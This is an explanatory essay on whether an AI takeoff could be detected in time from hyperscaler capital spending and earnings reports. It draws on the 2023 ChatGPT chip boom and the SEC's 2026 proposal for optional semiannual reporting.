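# Capital planning and earnings-reporting lags compared with the length of an AI takeoff

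## What has to happen before a takeoff shows in company accounts

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI systems do the research that improves AI. It begins when AI automates AI research and ends when AI far exceeds human experts. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the older term "intelligence explosion" for much the same event, in which years of advances happen in months or less.

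Nobody has observed a takeoff, and researchers disagree about how long one would last and what to measure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, contrasts two definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligent AI, and calls minutes to days fast, months to years moderate, and decades to centuries slow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic output, and defines a slow takeoff as one in which output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. A takeoff inside a laboratory could therefore be nearly complete by Bostrom's definition before it had any effect on economic output.

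Counting starts at the onset of the takeoff. Chan and colleagues concede that an intelligence explosion is tricky to define precisely and leave the definition to future work, so each takeoff scenario has its own milestone for the onset.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and other hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centers, spend the most on AI. They publish their capex every quarter and usually add guidance, a public forecast of their own revenue or spending.

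People look for a takeoff in company accounts partly because outsiders can see so little else. Developers use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues expect that much of the data needed to detect an onset will exist only inside the companies. Two participants interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) named as a milestone the moment when AI companies start keeping their models to themselves for a research advantage. A listed company that hides a model for a while must still include tens of billions of dollars in its accounts.

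Capex also puts money at risk, which gives it some weight as evidence. Sarma and colleagues treat the big technology firms' investment, more than $300 billion a year on their figures, as an implicit forecast of very capable AI, but they list reasons to discount it. The firms that invest most often make the boldest predictions too, so their spending does not independently confirm those predictions. Managers may spend because they fear losing to a rival, whatever they believe about when such AI will arrive. The hyperscalers also have a great deal of cash and few other investments that look as attractive. Capex reflects what managers expect or fear, so it is only indirect evidence of what their AI systems can do.

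*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track capital's share of their AI research spending as one of several signs that machines are taking over the research. Published capex is a much cruder measure because it combines research hardware with the servers that run products and advertising.

### One dollar, from decision to publication

Suppose that AI systems at a hyperscaler become good enough at research that more chips would clearly pay off. Managers first have to notice this, then approve a budget, sign orders for chips and construction, and later pay the suppliers or start a lease. The accountants close the quarter, and the company publishes its results some weeks later. The detection delay has four parts and runs from onset until the published figures show a change that observers can tell from noise.

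**Decision delay** runs from the onset to the approved budget. Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) shows managers partway through it. On October 29, 2025, the finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that the company needed more computing power than it had expected a quarter earlier. Meta was still planning its 2026 capacity, and Li forecast only that capex would grow by notably more dollars in 2026 than in 2025. Meta gave a dollar figure 91 days later, on January 28, 2026, when it forecast capex of up to $135 billion for the year (Goldman, *Meta beats on Q4 revenue*, 2026).

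**Booking delay** runs from the approval of the budget to the date the spending enters the accounts as capex, which is later than the date the order is signed. Meta's capex figure includes principal payments on finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases on credit. A leased building therefore enters Meta's capex payment by payment, long after the lease is signed. Meta also rents computing power from other cloud providers, but it records that rent as an operating expense, not capex. This demand adds to capex only if the provider builds something new to meet it, and the spending then appears in the provider's accounts.

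Booking delay differs from lead time, which is the time between deciding to invest and having working hardware. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that lead times range from almost nothing for rented chips to four or five years for a new chip factory. A company that pays its builders in stages books the first spending long before the data center works, so capex can rise well before computing power does.

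**Reporting lag** is the time from an event, here the booking of a payment, to the publication of figures that include it. Meta (2026) closed its third quarter on September 30, 2026, and published the results on October 21. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) covered the results the same day. A payment booked on the last day of the quarter therefore had a reporting lag of 21 days, and one booked on July 1 had a lag of 112 days. US filing deadlines would have allowed Meta more time. Most of the 112 days come from the length of the quarter, so faster accounting would do little to shorten the lag.

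**Confirmation delay** is the further wait until observers can tell the change from noise. One high figure is rarely enough, because deliveries are uneven and higher chip prices raise capex even when a company buys no more chips.

A sharp year-on-year rise in spending can also reflect plans announced months earlier. Gerut reported that Meta's capex had nearly doubled from a year earlier, but the company had already forecast a rise of about that size. In October 2025 it expected to spend $70–72 billion that year, and its January forecast of up to $135 billion was close to twice as much. Finding news in the October 2026 figures therefore meant comparing them with the guidance, not with the year before. By then Meta's forecast for 2026 was $135–145 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). The top of the January range had become the bottom of the new one, which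 is a real revision but much smaller than a doubling.

How far this problem extends depends on a company's planning horizon, which is how far ahead it has committed its spending. If that horizon is a year, most of the capex in the first quarters after a takeoff begins would come from decisions managers made beforehand.

Economists looking for a takeoff in national statistics face the same wait, with a stricter standard of evidence. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators, including information-processing equipment as a share of all business equipment. For each indicator, the researchers fit a trend to data that typically run from 1997 to 2019, simulate the range of later values that chance alone might produce, and compare the actual figures with that range. They treat a figure at or above the 95th percentile of the simulated values as strong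 evidence of takeoff.

The researchers compare one-year averages, which guards against false alarms but slows detection. One quarter after a sudden change, three of the four quarters in the average still predate it. In mid-2026 they saw no decisive evidence of takeoff. Two indicators reached the "strong" grade, but both were continuing long upward trends. The equipment share had climbed only to "mild", returning to its level in the early 2000s, when businesses also invested heavily in computing and no takeoff followed.

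### The timing condition

Noticing a takeoff helps only if somebody can still act. Response time is the time a government or company needs to act once it has noticed a signal. A spending signal is useful when

detection delay + response time < length of the takeoff

where the detection delay is the sum of the decision delay, the booking delay, the reporting lag and the confirmation delay.

This example uses invented numbers. Managers approve more spending 2 months after the takeoff begins, and the company makes the first large payments 3 months later. The quarter ends 1.5 months after those payments, and the company publishes its results a month later, so the reporting lag is 2.5 months. Observers wait for one more quarterly report before they believe the change is real. The government then needs 6 months to act.

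| Step (invented numbers) | Months | Months since onset |
|---|---|---|
| Decision delay | 2 | 2 |
| Booking delay | 3 | 5 |
| Reporting lag | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Confirmation delay | 3 | 10.5 |
| Response time | 6 | 16.5 |

If the takeoff lasts two years, the government finishes its six-month response 7.5 months before the takeoff ends. If it lasts one year, the signal arrives only six weeks before the end, which is too late to complete the response. Publishing reports on the day the quarter closes would save one month. Acting on the first unusual report, without waiting for another, would save three months but cause more false alarms.

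Response time is the largest item in the example and perhaps the easiest to change. Chan and colleagues note that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish. They want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. Governments would then do much of the work before the onset, so it would not add to the response time. They also warn that it may be too late to act once an intelligence explosion begins. If the last useful moment to act falls well before the end of the takeoff, the right-hand side of the condition must be correspondingly smaller.

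The vagueness of "onset" matters less than it might seem, because dating the onset three months earlier adds three months to both the detection delay and the length of the takeoff. The margin stays the same, since it depends only on when the figures come out, how long the response takes and when the takeoff ends. The margin will be wrong, however, if the two are measured from different milestones, for instance if the delays are added up from the day AI automates coding but the takeoff is measured from when AI automates all research.

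The two sides of the condition rest on different evidence. Companies have reacted to surprises before, so the delays can be calculated from the dates of their orders, construction and reports. For the length of a takeoff, there are only scenarios and models. Comparing the two can show which scenarios would leave time to act, but it provides no evidence that any of them is more likely.

### Reacting to a takeoff and anticipating one

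So far this section has considered only spending that follows the start of a takeoff. Epoch AI expects investors to behave in roughly this way because returns are uncertain and the sums enormous. They would expand computing power in steps of perhaps tenfold, selling the resulting products and looking at the returns before deciding on the next step. Their spending would react to returns more slowly as it grew, since Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold step adds about a year to the lead time.

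A takeoff might not set off even this reaction in time. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software faster and faster without needing more hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds it plausible that progress could keep accelerating in this way. Managers might still order more chips, because better software makes each chip more valuable, but the acceleration doesn't require them to. If they order none, the takeoff never shows up in capex, so the detection delay has no end.

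Other spending comes in anticipation of a takeoff. On Meta's October 2025 call, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that some people expect superintelligence in a few years and others in five, seven or more, and that the right strategy was to "aggressively front-load building capacity" to be ready for the most optimistic cases. Managers who think this way approve the budget before any takeoff begins, which makes the decision delay negative. If the decision in the invented example comes 12 months before the onset, the detection delay becomes −12 + 3 + 2.5 + 3, or −3.5 months, so the figures would stand out from noise before the onset. A government that takes six months to respond would then finish 2.5 months after the onset, quick enough for some very short takeoffs.

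Anticipatory spending is hard to interpret. Zuckerberg also said that if superintelligence came late, Meta would use the extra computing power in its core business and, in the worst case, slow new construction for a while. On that reasoning, Meta builds early whether the takeoff is one year away or seven, so its building is little evidence of which is true. Anticipatory spending can alert a government, but a government that launched an emergency response at every record budget might do so for years before an onset, or without one ever coming. Reactive spending comes later but is better evidence that something has already changed inside the companies.

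## From ChatGPT to record chip orders, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The release set off a rush for AI chips that few companies had budgeted for, though it was not a takeoff. Its exact date makes it possible to count how long each kind of published figure took to change. The relevant companies are Nvidia, the biggest maker of the chips used to train AI models, and four of its largest customers: Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta.

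### Nvidia's forecast of May 2023

Nvidia's first earnings report after ChatGPT's release came 84 days later, on February 22, 2023 (Nvidia, 2023). It covered the quarter that ended on January 29, so two of the three months fell after the release. Total revenue was $6.05 billion, up 2% from the previous quarter and down 21% from a year earlier, and showed no sign of an AI boom.

The results reported on May 24 looked only a little better. Revenue for the quarter to April 30 was $7.19 billion, up 19% from the previous quarter but down 13% from a year earlier. Data center revenue reached a record $4.28 billion, but sales of gaming chips fell 38% from a year earlier and pulled the total down.

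Nvidia forecast revenue of $11.00 billion, plus or minus 2%, for the quarter ending in July. Analysts had expected about $7.2 billion, according to Bloomberg News' *Nvidia ignites AI-related stock rally after 'blow-out' forecast* (2023), so the forecast was 53% above their estimate. Gordon (2023) reported that night in *Nvidia surges past $900B market value after forecast surprise* that the shares rose almost 25% in extended trading. They had already roughly doubled since January. Investors had evidently been betting on AI demand for months, while analysts' revenue estimates had hardly moved.

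Nvidia's revenue exceeded even the new forecast. On August 23 the company reported $13.5 billion for the July quarter, and revenue reached $22.1 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2024, up 265% from a year earlier.

### What the four buyers spent

Over the same months the cloud companies' capex went down. The table gives each company's own figure, in billions of dollars.

| Quarter | Microsoft | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta | Total |
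|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 6.8 | 7.6 | 16.6 | 9.2 | 40.2 |
| Q1 2023 | 7.8 | 6.3 | 14.2 | 7.1 | 35.4 |
| Q2 2023 | 10.7 | 6.9 | 11.5 | 6.4 | 35.5 |
| Q3 2023 | 11.2 | 8.1 | 12.5 | 6.8 | 38.6 |
| Q4 2023 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 14.6 | 7.9 | 45.0 |
| Q1 2024 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 14.9 | 6.7 | 47.6 |
| Q2 2024 | 19.0 | 13.2 | 17.6 | 8.5 | 58.3 |
| Q3 2024 | 20.0 | 13.1 | 22.6 | 9.2 | 64.9 |
| Q4 2024 | 22.6 | 14.3 | 27.8 | 14.8 | 79.5 |

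The columns are not strictly comparable because Microsoft includes new finance leases, Meta includes the principal it repays on such leases, and Alphabet and Amazon count only cash purchases. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* avoids this problem by calculating every company's figure from the same tags in its regulatory filings. The companies' own definitions are good enough for a rough count of months. The four quarters of 2024 add up to $250 billion, close to the $251 billion in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, which adds finance leases for three of the companies.

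Total capex fell by 12% in the first full quarter after ChatGPT's release and did not pass its old level until the last quarter of 2023. In retrospect, the turning point was the second quarter of 2023. Epoch AI fits its growth trend to the data after that quarter and finds growth of about 70% a year. The totals above give nearly the same rate from that quarter to the end of 2024. But the second quarter was a low point, and anyone reading the figures that August would have seen two flat quarters after a fall.

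Later accounts tend to make this wait seem shorter than it was. John Dinsdale, chief analyst at Synergy Research Group, told CIO Dive that quarterly hyperscale capex had "ballooned" since the launch of ChatGPT. That was true over three years, but capex shrank in the first six months.

Meta's guidance was even more misleading. Before ChatGPT's release, the company expected to spend $34–37 billion in 2023. On February 1, two months after the release, Meta (2023) cut the range to $30–33 billion. It had cancelled several data center projects to switch to a cheaper design that could run both AI and other work, and it wrote off $1.34 billion of data center assets. In April Meta kept the range unchanged but put more of the money into capacity for generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, a shift that was visible only in its commentary.

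In July Meta cut the range again, to $27–30 billion, and in October narrowed it to $27–29 billion. By then the midpoint was 21% lower than before ChatGPT's release. Anyone using Meta's capex guidance to gauge demand for AI would have misjudged its direction for most of a year. Meta spent $28.1 billion in 2023, down from $32.0 billion in 2022.

### Months from the release to a clear change

Counting the delay requires a rule for when a figure has "clearly moved". The rule here has one part for results and another for forecasts:

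- A reported figure has clearly moved when it is at least 20% above the quarter in which ChatGPT came out, and also above the same quarter a year earlier.
- A forecast has clearly moved when its midpoint is at least 20% above what the company earned or spent in the latest completed period of the same length.

Results have to pass both the year-over-year and quarter-over-quarter comparisons because either one alone gives false alarms. Meta's capex in the first quarter of 2023 was 28% higher than a year before, which could be mistaken for a response to ChatGPT, but it was 23% lower than in the previous quarter. Nvidia's revenue for the April quarter was higher than in the previous quarter but still lower than a year before.

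One entry in the table is an exception to the rule. On April 25, 2023, Microsoft (2023) told investors to expect "a material sequential increase" in capex, meaning a rise from the previous quarter, because of investments in AI infrastructure. The finance chief, Amy Hood, gave no number, so the forecast can't meet the 20% test. The table includes it because it is the earliest public sign of the boom in any of these companies' forecasts or results.

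| Published figure | First clear move | Date | Months after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's guidance, in words (Microsoft) | "Material" rise expected | Apr 25, 2023 | 4.8 |
| Supplier's guidance (Nvidia) | $11.0bn, after a quarter of $7.2bn | May 24, 2023 | 5.7 |
| First buyer's reported capex (Microsoft) | $10.7bn, from $6.8bn | Jul 25, 2023 | 7.8 |
| Supplier's reported revenue (Nvidia) | $13.5bn, from $6.05bn | Aug 23, 2023 | 8.7 |
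| Alphabet's reported capex | $11.0bn, from $7.6bn | Jan 30, 2024 | 14.0 |
| Buyer's guidance, in dollars (Meta) | $35–40bn, after a year of $28.1bn | Apr 24, 2024 | 16.8 |
| Four buyers' combined capex | $58.3bn, from $40.2bn | Aug 1, 2024 | 20.0 |
| Amazon's reported capex | $22.6bn, from $16.6bn | Oct 31, 2024 | 23.0 |
| Meta's reported capex | $14.8bn, from $9.2bn | Jan 29, 2025 | 26.0 |

The threshold is arbitrary, and a few results fall just short of it. In February 2024, Meta (2024) forecast spending of $30–37 billion for the year, with a midpoint 19% above its 2023 spending. The forecast passed the threshold only in April, when Meta raised the range. Combined capex in the first quarter of 2024 was 18% above the release quarter. A 15% threshold would move both rows about three months earlier without changing the table's order.

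The combined figure is also delayed until the last company reports. In *Hyperscaler capital expenditure, quarterly*, Poleg holds back each quarter's total until Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and the software company Oracle have all reported, because a partial total would look like a fall in spending. This added little delay in the summer of 2024, when the four buyers in the table reported within about ten days of each other.

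Reporting lag accounts for a modest part of the early delays. Nvidia published its results 24 days after the quarter closed. Microsoft's April–June quarter began 122 days after ChatGPT's release, and its results came out 115 days later. So about half of Microsoft's 237-day delay passed before any payment could count toward that quarter, while managers were still deciding and suppliers were still filling orders. At Meta, the delay was more than two years, and reporting lag explains little of it.

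### Why the supplier's forecast moved before most of the spending

Part of the explanation is that the same chip purchase was a much larger share of Nvidia's revenue than of its buyers' capex. Nvidia's forecast was $3.8 billion, or 53%, higher than the revenue it had just reported. If the four cloud companies had paid for every extra chip, which they did not, their combined capex would have risen by 11%. Data centers already brought in 60% of Nvidia's revenue, while the buyers' capex also covered ordinary servers, land and buildings and, at Amazon, the retail business.

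The buyers were also cutting spending elsewhere, as Meta did on non-AI servers. Between the last quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2023, Microsoft's quarterly capex rose by $3.9 billion while Amazon's fell by $5.1 billion. Amazon's cut hid Microsoft's increase in the total, though Microsoft was the only company already responding. On the April call, Hood described customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, as still cautious and looking for ways to cut their bills.

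A forecast can also show demand earlier than reported results do. In May, Nvidia could count the orders it held and estimate what it would ship by the end of July. Those chips could not appear in the buyers' capex until they were delivered, and often appeared later. Meta, for instance, counts equipment as capex when the company pays for it. At the end of September 2023, Meta owed $4.5 billion for property and equipment that was already on its books but not yet in its capex, an amount equal to two-thirds of the capex it reported for that quarter.

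The chip shortage also held down reported spending, at least for a time, even as demand rose. In May 2023 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company was "significantly increasing our supply to meet surging demand", but customers' orders did not count as capex until the extra chips arrived. When Meta lowered its 2023 capex range in July, it said that delays in projects and equipment deliveries had pushed some spending into 2024, and that it had not reduced its overall investment plans.

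Meta attributed its cut to late deliveries and savings on non-AI servers, but did not say how much came from each or which equipment was late. Despite the supply problems, Microsoft's capex jumped that same spring, perhaps because the company had ordered earlier. Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and ran the data centers that OpenAI used, so its managers had an unusually good view of what was coming.

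Because of the shortage, Nvidia could only forecast what it expected to ship, so its $11 billion forecast was closer to a measure of supply than of demand. The forecast might have been much the same if demand had been twice as high. Nvidia's revenue then climbed quarter by quarter instead of jumping once, as one would expect if supply was the limit, though demand was probably still growing too. Capex and chip revenue can therefore show that a shock has occurred long before they show how large it is. Prices may be a better guide to its size while supply is fixed.

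Suppliers don't always signal a change first. Microsoft, a buyer with inside knowledge, gave its April guidance 29 days before Nvidia gave its own, and Microsoft's reported capex rose a month before Nvidia's reported revenue. Nvidia's advantage was that it put a number on the change. Microsoft's word, "material", could have meant 10% or 50% (it turned out to be 37%), and Hood reminded listeners in the next sentence that quarterly spending normally varies. A careful observer would have taken the remark seriously but waited for firmer evidence, which Nvidia provided in May.

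Microsoft also reported on that call that its service for renting OpenAI's models had more than 2,500 customers, ten times as many as a quarter earlier. Yet Hood expected AI services to add only about one percentage point to Azure's growth in the next quarter. Even a fast-growing new product can be too small to noticeably affect the results of a company with more than $50 billion in quarterly revenue.

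### How far the case carries over to a takeoff

ChatGPT was public from its first day, so every rival could try it and every cloud company's board could ask what the plan was. A takeoff could instead begin inside one laboratory that has good reasons to keep quiet, and then only that laboratory and perhaps its cloud provider would know to order more chips. The 2023 figures give some idea of how visible those orders would be, since Microsoft's early rise was clear in its own accounts but did not show in the four companies' total. It therefore makes sense to follow each company separately, although this also produces more false alarms, such as Meta's 28%.

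The measured lag also depends on the starting date. OpenAI finished training GPT-4, a more capable model than the one first used in ChatGPT, in August 2022 but didn't release it until March 14, 2023. Nvidia's forecast came about nine months after training ended and 71 days after the release. Both starting dates are defensible, but the earlier one is the better comparison for a hidden takeoff, because the lag then begins when the capability exists, even if nobody outside knows about it. The capex boom surely had more causes than ChatGPT, so some of the later rows in the table may reflect events well after November 2022.

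There are also good reasons to expect a faster reaction next time. In late 2022 the technology companies were cutting costs, and Meta was laying off about 11,000 people when ChatGPT appeared. Managers had never seen how quickly demand for AI could grow, and disbelief probably caused some of the delay. They now follow AI closely and have spent years building the supply chains they need to expand. Meta took 511 days after ChatGPT's release to publish a capex forecast that passed the 20% test, but only 91 days after its own warning of October 2025. The second interval starts later in the process, when managers had already noticed the demand, so the real gain is smaller than the 420-day difference, but it is probably not zero.

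Noise may be a bigger obstacle now than it was in 2023. The 20% rule worked because combined capex had been nearly flat, so a rise of that size was informative. At the growth rate Epoch AI measured, capex rises by 20% about every four months without any new shock. To identify a shock, an observer would have to show that spending had departed from both this steep trend and guidance that already allowed for it. Another shock like ChatGPT could therefore bring orders sooner and still take as long to recognize.

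## The US proposal to let companies report twice a year

Every reported figure in the ChatGPT case came from a company that publishes its accounts four times a year. On May 5, 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, proposed letting companies report twice a year instead. Anyone watching capex for signs of a takeoff might then wait three months longer for the same information.

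### What companies must publish now

A US public company files three quarterly reports a year on Form 10-Q and an annual report on Form 10-K, which also covers the fourth quarter. Larger companies have 40 days after the quarter ends to file Form 10-Q and the rest have 45, according to the SEC's proposal, *Semiannual Reporting* (2026). The largest companies have 60 days for Form 10-K.

Investors usually get the main numbers earlier, in an earnings release. No general rule requires a company to publish one, hold a conference call or give guidance, but a company that does publish its results this way must also send the release to the SEC on Form 8-K. Companies use the same form to report certain important events, generally within four business days.

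These documents differ in how much they must reveal about investment:

| Document | Deadline | Capex | Purchase commitments | Leases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings release | None | Company's choice | Company's choice | Company's choice |
| Form 10-Q | 40 or 45 days after the quarter | Cash paid since the fiscal year began | Material changes since the annual report | Material changes since the annual report |
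| Form 10-K | 60 to 90 days after the year | Cash paid in the year | Material commitments, including those for capex | Schedule of future payments, plus significant leases that have not yet begun |
| Form 8-K | 4 business days after the event | No regular figure | Material contracts outside ordinary business | Material contracts outside ordinary business |

Commitments and leases can give earlier warning than capex. Form 8-K could in principle disclose them very quickly, but a hyperscaler can usually treat chip purchases as ordinary business and make them without filing the form. A contract to buy property or equipment still counts as material if the price exceeds 15% of the company's fixed assets. A company with $200 billion of fixed assets could therefore sign a $29 billion order without reaching the threshold, and outsiders might first learn of it from the next quarterly or annual report.

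### What Form 10-S would change

A company that chose semiannual reporting under the SEC's proposal would replace its three 10-Qs with a single Form 10-S covering the first six months of its fiscal year. The new form would have the same kinds of content as a 10-Q, including a cash flow statement, so it would still show capex. It would also still be due 40 or 45 days after the period ends, but the period would be twice as long. Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026) gives the deadline as August 9 or August 14 for a company whose fiscal year is the calendar year. The second half would be reported only as part of the annual total, so readers would have to subtract the first half to find it.

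US companies also filed half-yearly reports from 1955 to 1970. Those reports contained little more than sales and profits, with no cash flow statement, so they would have been almost useless for tracking capex. The proposed Form 10-S would leave out much less information.

Once a year, companies would choose between quarterly and twice-yearly reports by ticking a box on the cover of Form 10-K, and the choice would bind them for the whole fiscal year. A hyperscaler that chose quarterly reports in February could not skip its third-quarter report because its laboratory made a major AI advance in July. It would have to choose twice-yearly reports in advance, and that choice would be public.

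Companies that chose Form 10-S could still publish quarterly earnings releases, and Deloitte and the SEC call companies that do this hybrid reporters. Their releases would not need an outside accountant's review or the machine-readable tags that companies attach to figures in a 10-Q. Epoch AI builds its hyperscaler capex series from those tags, so the series could have gaps even if a company kept announcing its capex every quarter.

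### How old a change is when it appears

Suppose a company makes a payment on a random day of a reporting period that lasts P days, and publishes its figures L days after the period ends. The payment is then P/2 + L days old on average when the figures appear. The worst case is a payment on the first day, which is P + L days old. With 91 days in a quarter and 182 in a half-year, the ages in days are:

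| Publication after the period ends | Quarterly, average | Quarterly, worst case | Half-yearly, average | Half-yearly, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days (Meta's results, October 2026) | 67 | 112 | 112 | 203 |
| 40 days (deadline for larger companies' interim reports) | 86 | 131 | 131 | 222 |
| 60 days (deadline for the largest companies' annual reports) | 106 | 151 | 151 | 242 |

Half-yearly reporting would add about 46 days to the average reporting lag and 91 days to the worst case, however quickly the company publishes. The average lag would then be as long as the worst case is now.

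A lasting rise in spending takes longer to notice than a single payment, because the first report averages the old rate with the new one. If a company's flat capex jumps by 30% on a random day and stays there, the increase in the first report passes the 20% threshold from the ChatGPT case only if the jump came in the first third of the reporting period. Otherwise observers have to wait for the next report. If results come out 21 days after each period of P days, the wait averages 7P/6 + 21 days. Moving from quarterly to half-yearly reports therefore raises the average wait from 127 days to 233 and the longest possible wait from 173 days to 324.

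Waiting for a second report to confirm the first would also take six months instead of three. In the invented example with a detection delay of 10.5 months, half-yearly reporting would raise the delay to 15 months, so the signal of a one-year takeoff would arrive three months after it ended.

### The arguments and the comments

The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, wants more companies to go public and stay public. In the *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* (2026), he argued that rigid rules had kept companies and their investors from deciding how often to report. The SEC estimates that a company switching to the semiannual Form 10-S would save an average of $198,000 a year in direct costs. It gives the example of biotechnology companies with no revenue yet, whose investors may care more about clinical trials than about quarterly accounts.

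Supporters also blame quarterly reporting for short-term thinking. FCLTGlobal, a nonprofit that promotes long-term investing, told the SEC that the quarterly cycle distorts managers' decisions and attracts short-term investors. If that is right, quarterly reports may reduce the investment they measure. Arthur Kraft and colleagues, whose 2018 study the SEC cites, found that investment fell substantially at US companies that moved to more frequent reporting between 1950 and 1970, but studies of later changes in reporting frequency in Britain and Singapore found little effect. Hyperscalers have raised their capex steeply while reporting every quarter, so the reports probably don't restrain them much.

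Investors' organizations mostly oppose the proposal. The Council of Institutional Investors, in its *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026), called the 10-Q a "reality check" on share prices and doubted that quarterly reporting deters many companies from going public. Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, reported similar objections from three other professional bodies, which expected wider information gaps and higher costs for advisers and their clients. One of them, the CFA Institute (2026), had surveyed investors before the proposal came out, and 85% of respondents thought that managers' pay and incentives mattered significantly more for long-term decisions than a 90-day change in reporting.

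Some of the research in the SEC's own review supports the critics. The review cites Robert Stoumbos's finding that the gap between what insiders and outsiders know grows steadily between earnings announcements. Studies abroad have linked less frequent reporting to fewer analysts following a company, which would remove some of the people most likely to notice an odd capex figure.

Others take a middle position. CCMR (2026), a research committee on capital markets, found the potential benefits unclear. The Shadow SEC (2026), a group of academics who comment on SEC policy, had said in September 2025 that it would be best to keep quarterly reports mandatory and second best to make half-yearly reports optional. Rice Business' *10-Q Rarely Breaks Earnings News* describes academics who favor letting companies choose but value the 10-Q as a standard record for comparing companies.

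By the July 6 deadline for public comments, the SEC had received more than 63,000 individual letters about the plan, and over 66,000 more people had signed form letters, according to Goodwin's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026). Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University who kept a running count, found that 99.5% of more than 170,000 letters opposed the plan as of August 8, according to Roland's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests* (2026).

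Such numbers can come from organized campaigns, so they are a poor guide to what companies and professional investors think. When the SEC asked a similar question in 2018, it received just 89 letters, mostly from institutions. Zach's *SEC Semi-Annual Reporting 2018 Comment Letter Tracker (S7-26-18)* counts 36 against, 36 with conditions and 11 in favor. In a Nasdaq survey from the same period, 75% of 183 listed companies thought half-yearly reporting would benefit them or their investors. The CFA Institute also points out that a letter from a major company or association can have more influence on the SEC than many others.

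Opponents say that companies could "go dark" for six months at a time. Atkins has replied that the opponents' letters reflect "a misunderstanding", according to their campaign site, Keep It Quarterly, in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026). The proposal would allow companies to go dark but not require it, and the risk is probably greatest among small companies that few analysts follow.

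Four accounting professors at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School argue that the SEC overstates the benefits of half-yearly reporting and understates its harms, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (November 24, 2026). One of the four, Richard Lambert, co-wrote a theoretical paper that the SEC cites, which found that better mandatory disclosure generally lowers companies' cost of capital.

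### Would hyperscalers use the option?

The savings would give them little reason to report less often. In the Nasdaq survey, the highest reporting cost for any company was $7 million a quarter, or about $8.9 million after inflation. At that price, dropping two reports a year would save less than $18 million, around 0.013% of the $135 billion at the low end of Meta's 2026 capex forecast.

Hyperscalers also have several reasons to keep reporting every quarter. Many analysts and large funds follow them and expect quarterly figures. Lenders often require quarterly accounts, and banks that sell a company's new bonds or shares usually want an accountant's assurance on recent figures. Under current auditing standards, the accountant can give that assurance only for dates less than 135 days after the end of the last period it audited or reviewed, so a company that reports twice a year could find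 it harder to borrow once that limit has passed. Companies also often bar employees who know unpublished results from trading the company's shares, so fewer reports could mean fewer chances for them to sell.

Britain's experience suggests that large companies would keep publishing headline numbers every quarter. After Britain dropped its quarterly requirement in 2014, fewer than 10% of companies had stopped issuing quarterly reports by the end of 2015. But the British reports had been much thinner than a 10-Q, and many had contained no sales or profit figures, so companies had less to gain by dropping them. In the United States, larger companies already issue an earnings release with about 92% of their periodic reports. The SEC's cost estimates assume that 20% of all companies would switch, but the agency says it can't predict the number with certainty.

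Austria may offer a better warning. When it lifted a quarterly reporting requirement, only a few companies stopped reporting, but most dropped the notes to their accounts. A hyperscaler's notes typically include details of leases and purchase commitments, which indicate future spending. A hyperscaler that switched to filing twice a year could still announce its capex every quarter but leave out those details for the first and third quarters. The omission would be easy to miss because capex charts would still have four points a year.

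A takeoff might also give a hyperscaler a stronger reason to switch to half-yearly reports. The SEC lists as a possible benefit that competitors would get less information, and get it later. Today that probably matters little to a company that advertises its spending to impress investors. But a company that believed its AI systems had put it months ahead might value three months of secrecy at far more than $18 million, though it would have to tick the box before the fiscal year's first quarterly report was due. An unexplained switch by a hyperscaler would be worth investigating.

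Smaller suppliers are more likely to switch. They would save more relative to their revenue, and only 56% of the periodic reports from companies in the SEC's "smaller" category come with an earnings release. Observers might therefore lose quarterly figures from some makers of data center equipment but still get them from the buyers. Monthly data from other sources could fill part of the gap.

### What the rule's history says about response time

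The SEC asked for comments on reporting frequency in December 2018 and held a public discussion in July 2019, but took no further action. In September 2025, President Donald Trump recommended six-month reporting, and Atkins promised to prioritize a proposal. The Long-Term Stock Exchange petitioned for the change on September 30. The SEC published its proposal 217 days later, and the comment period ended 62 days after that.

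By December 5, 2026, another 152 days had passed without any report that the SEC had adopted the rule. By then, the second attempt had lasted 14 months and the whole effort almost eight years. If the SEC acts soon, the first forms could arrive in August 2027, about 23 months after the president's recommendation, based on the example calendar in Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S*.

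The proposal is ordinary rulemaking, with no emergency to speed it up. But the president and the head of the agency both wanted the change, and the rule would mostly relax an existing duty. Companies could more strongly resist a rule that forced them to publish more about AI spending.

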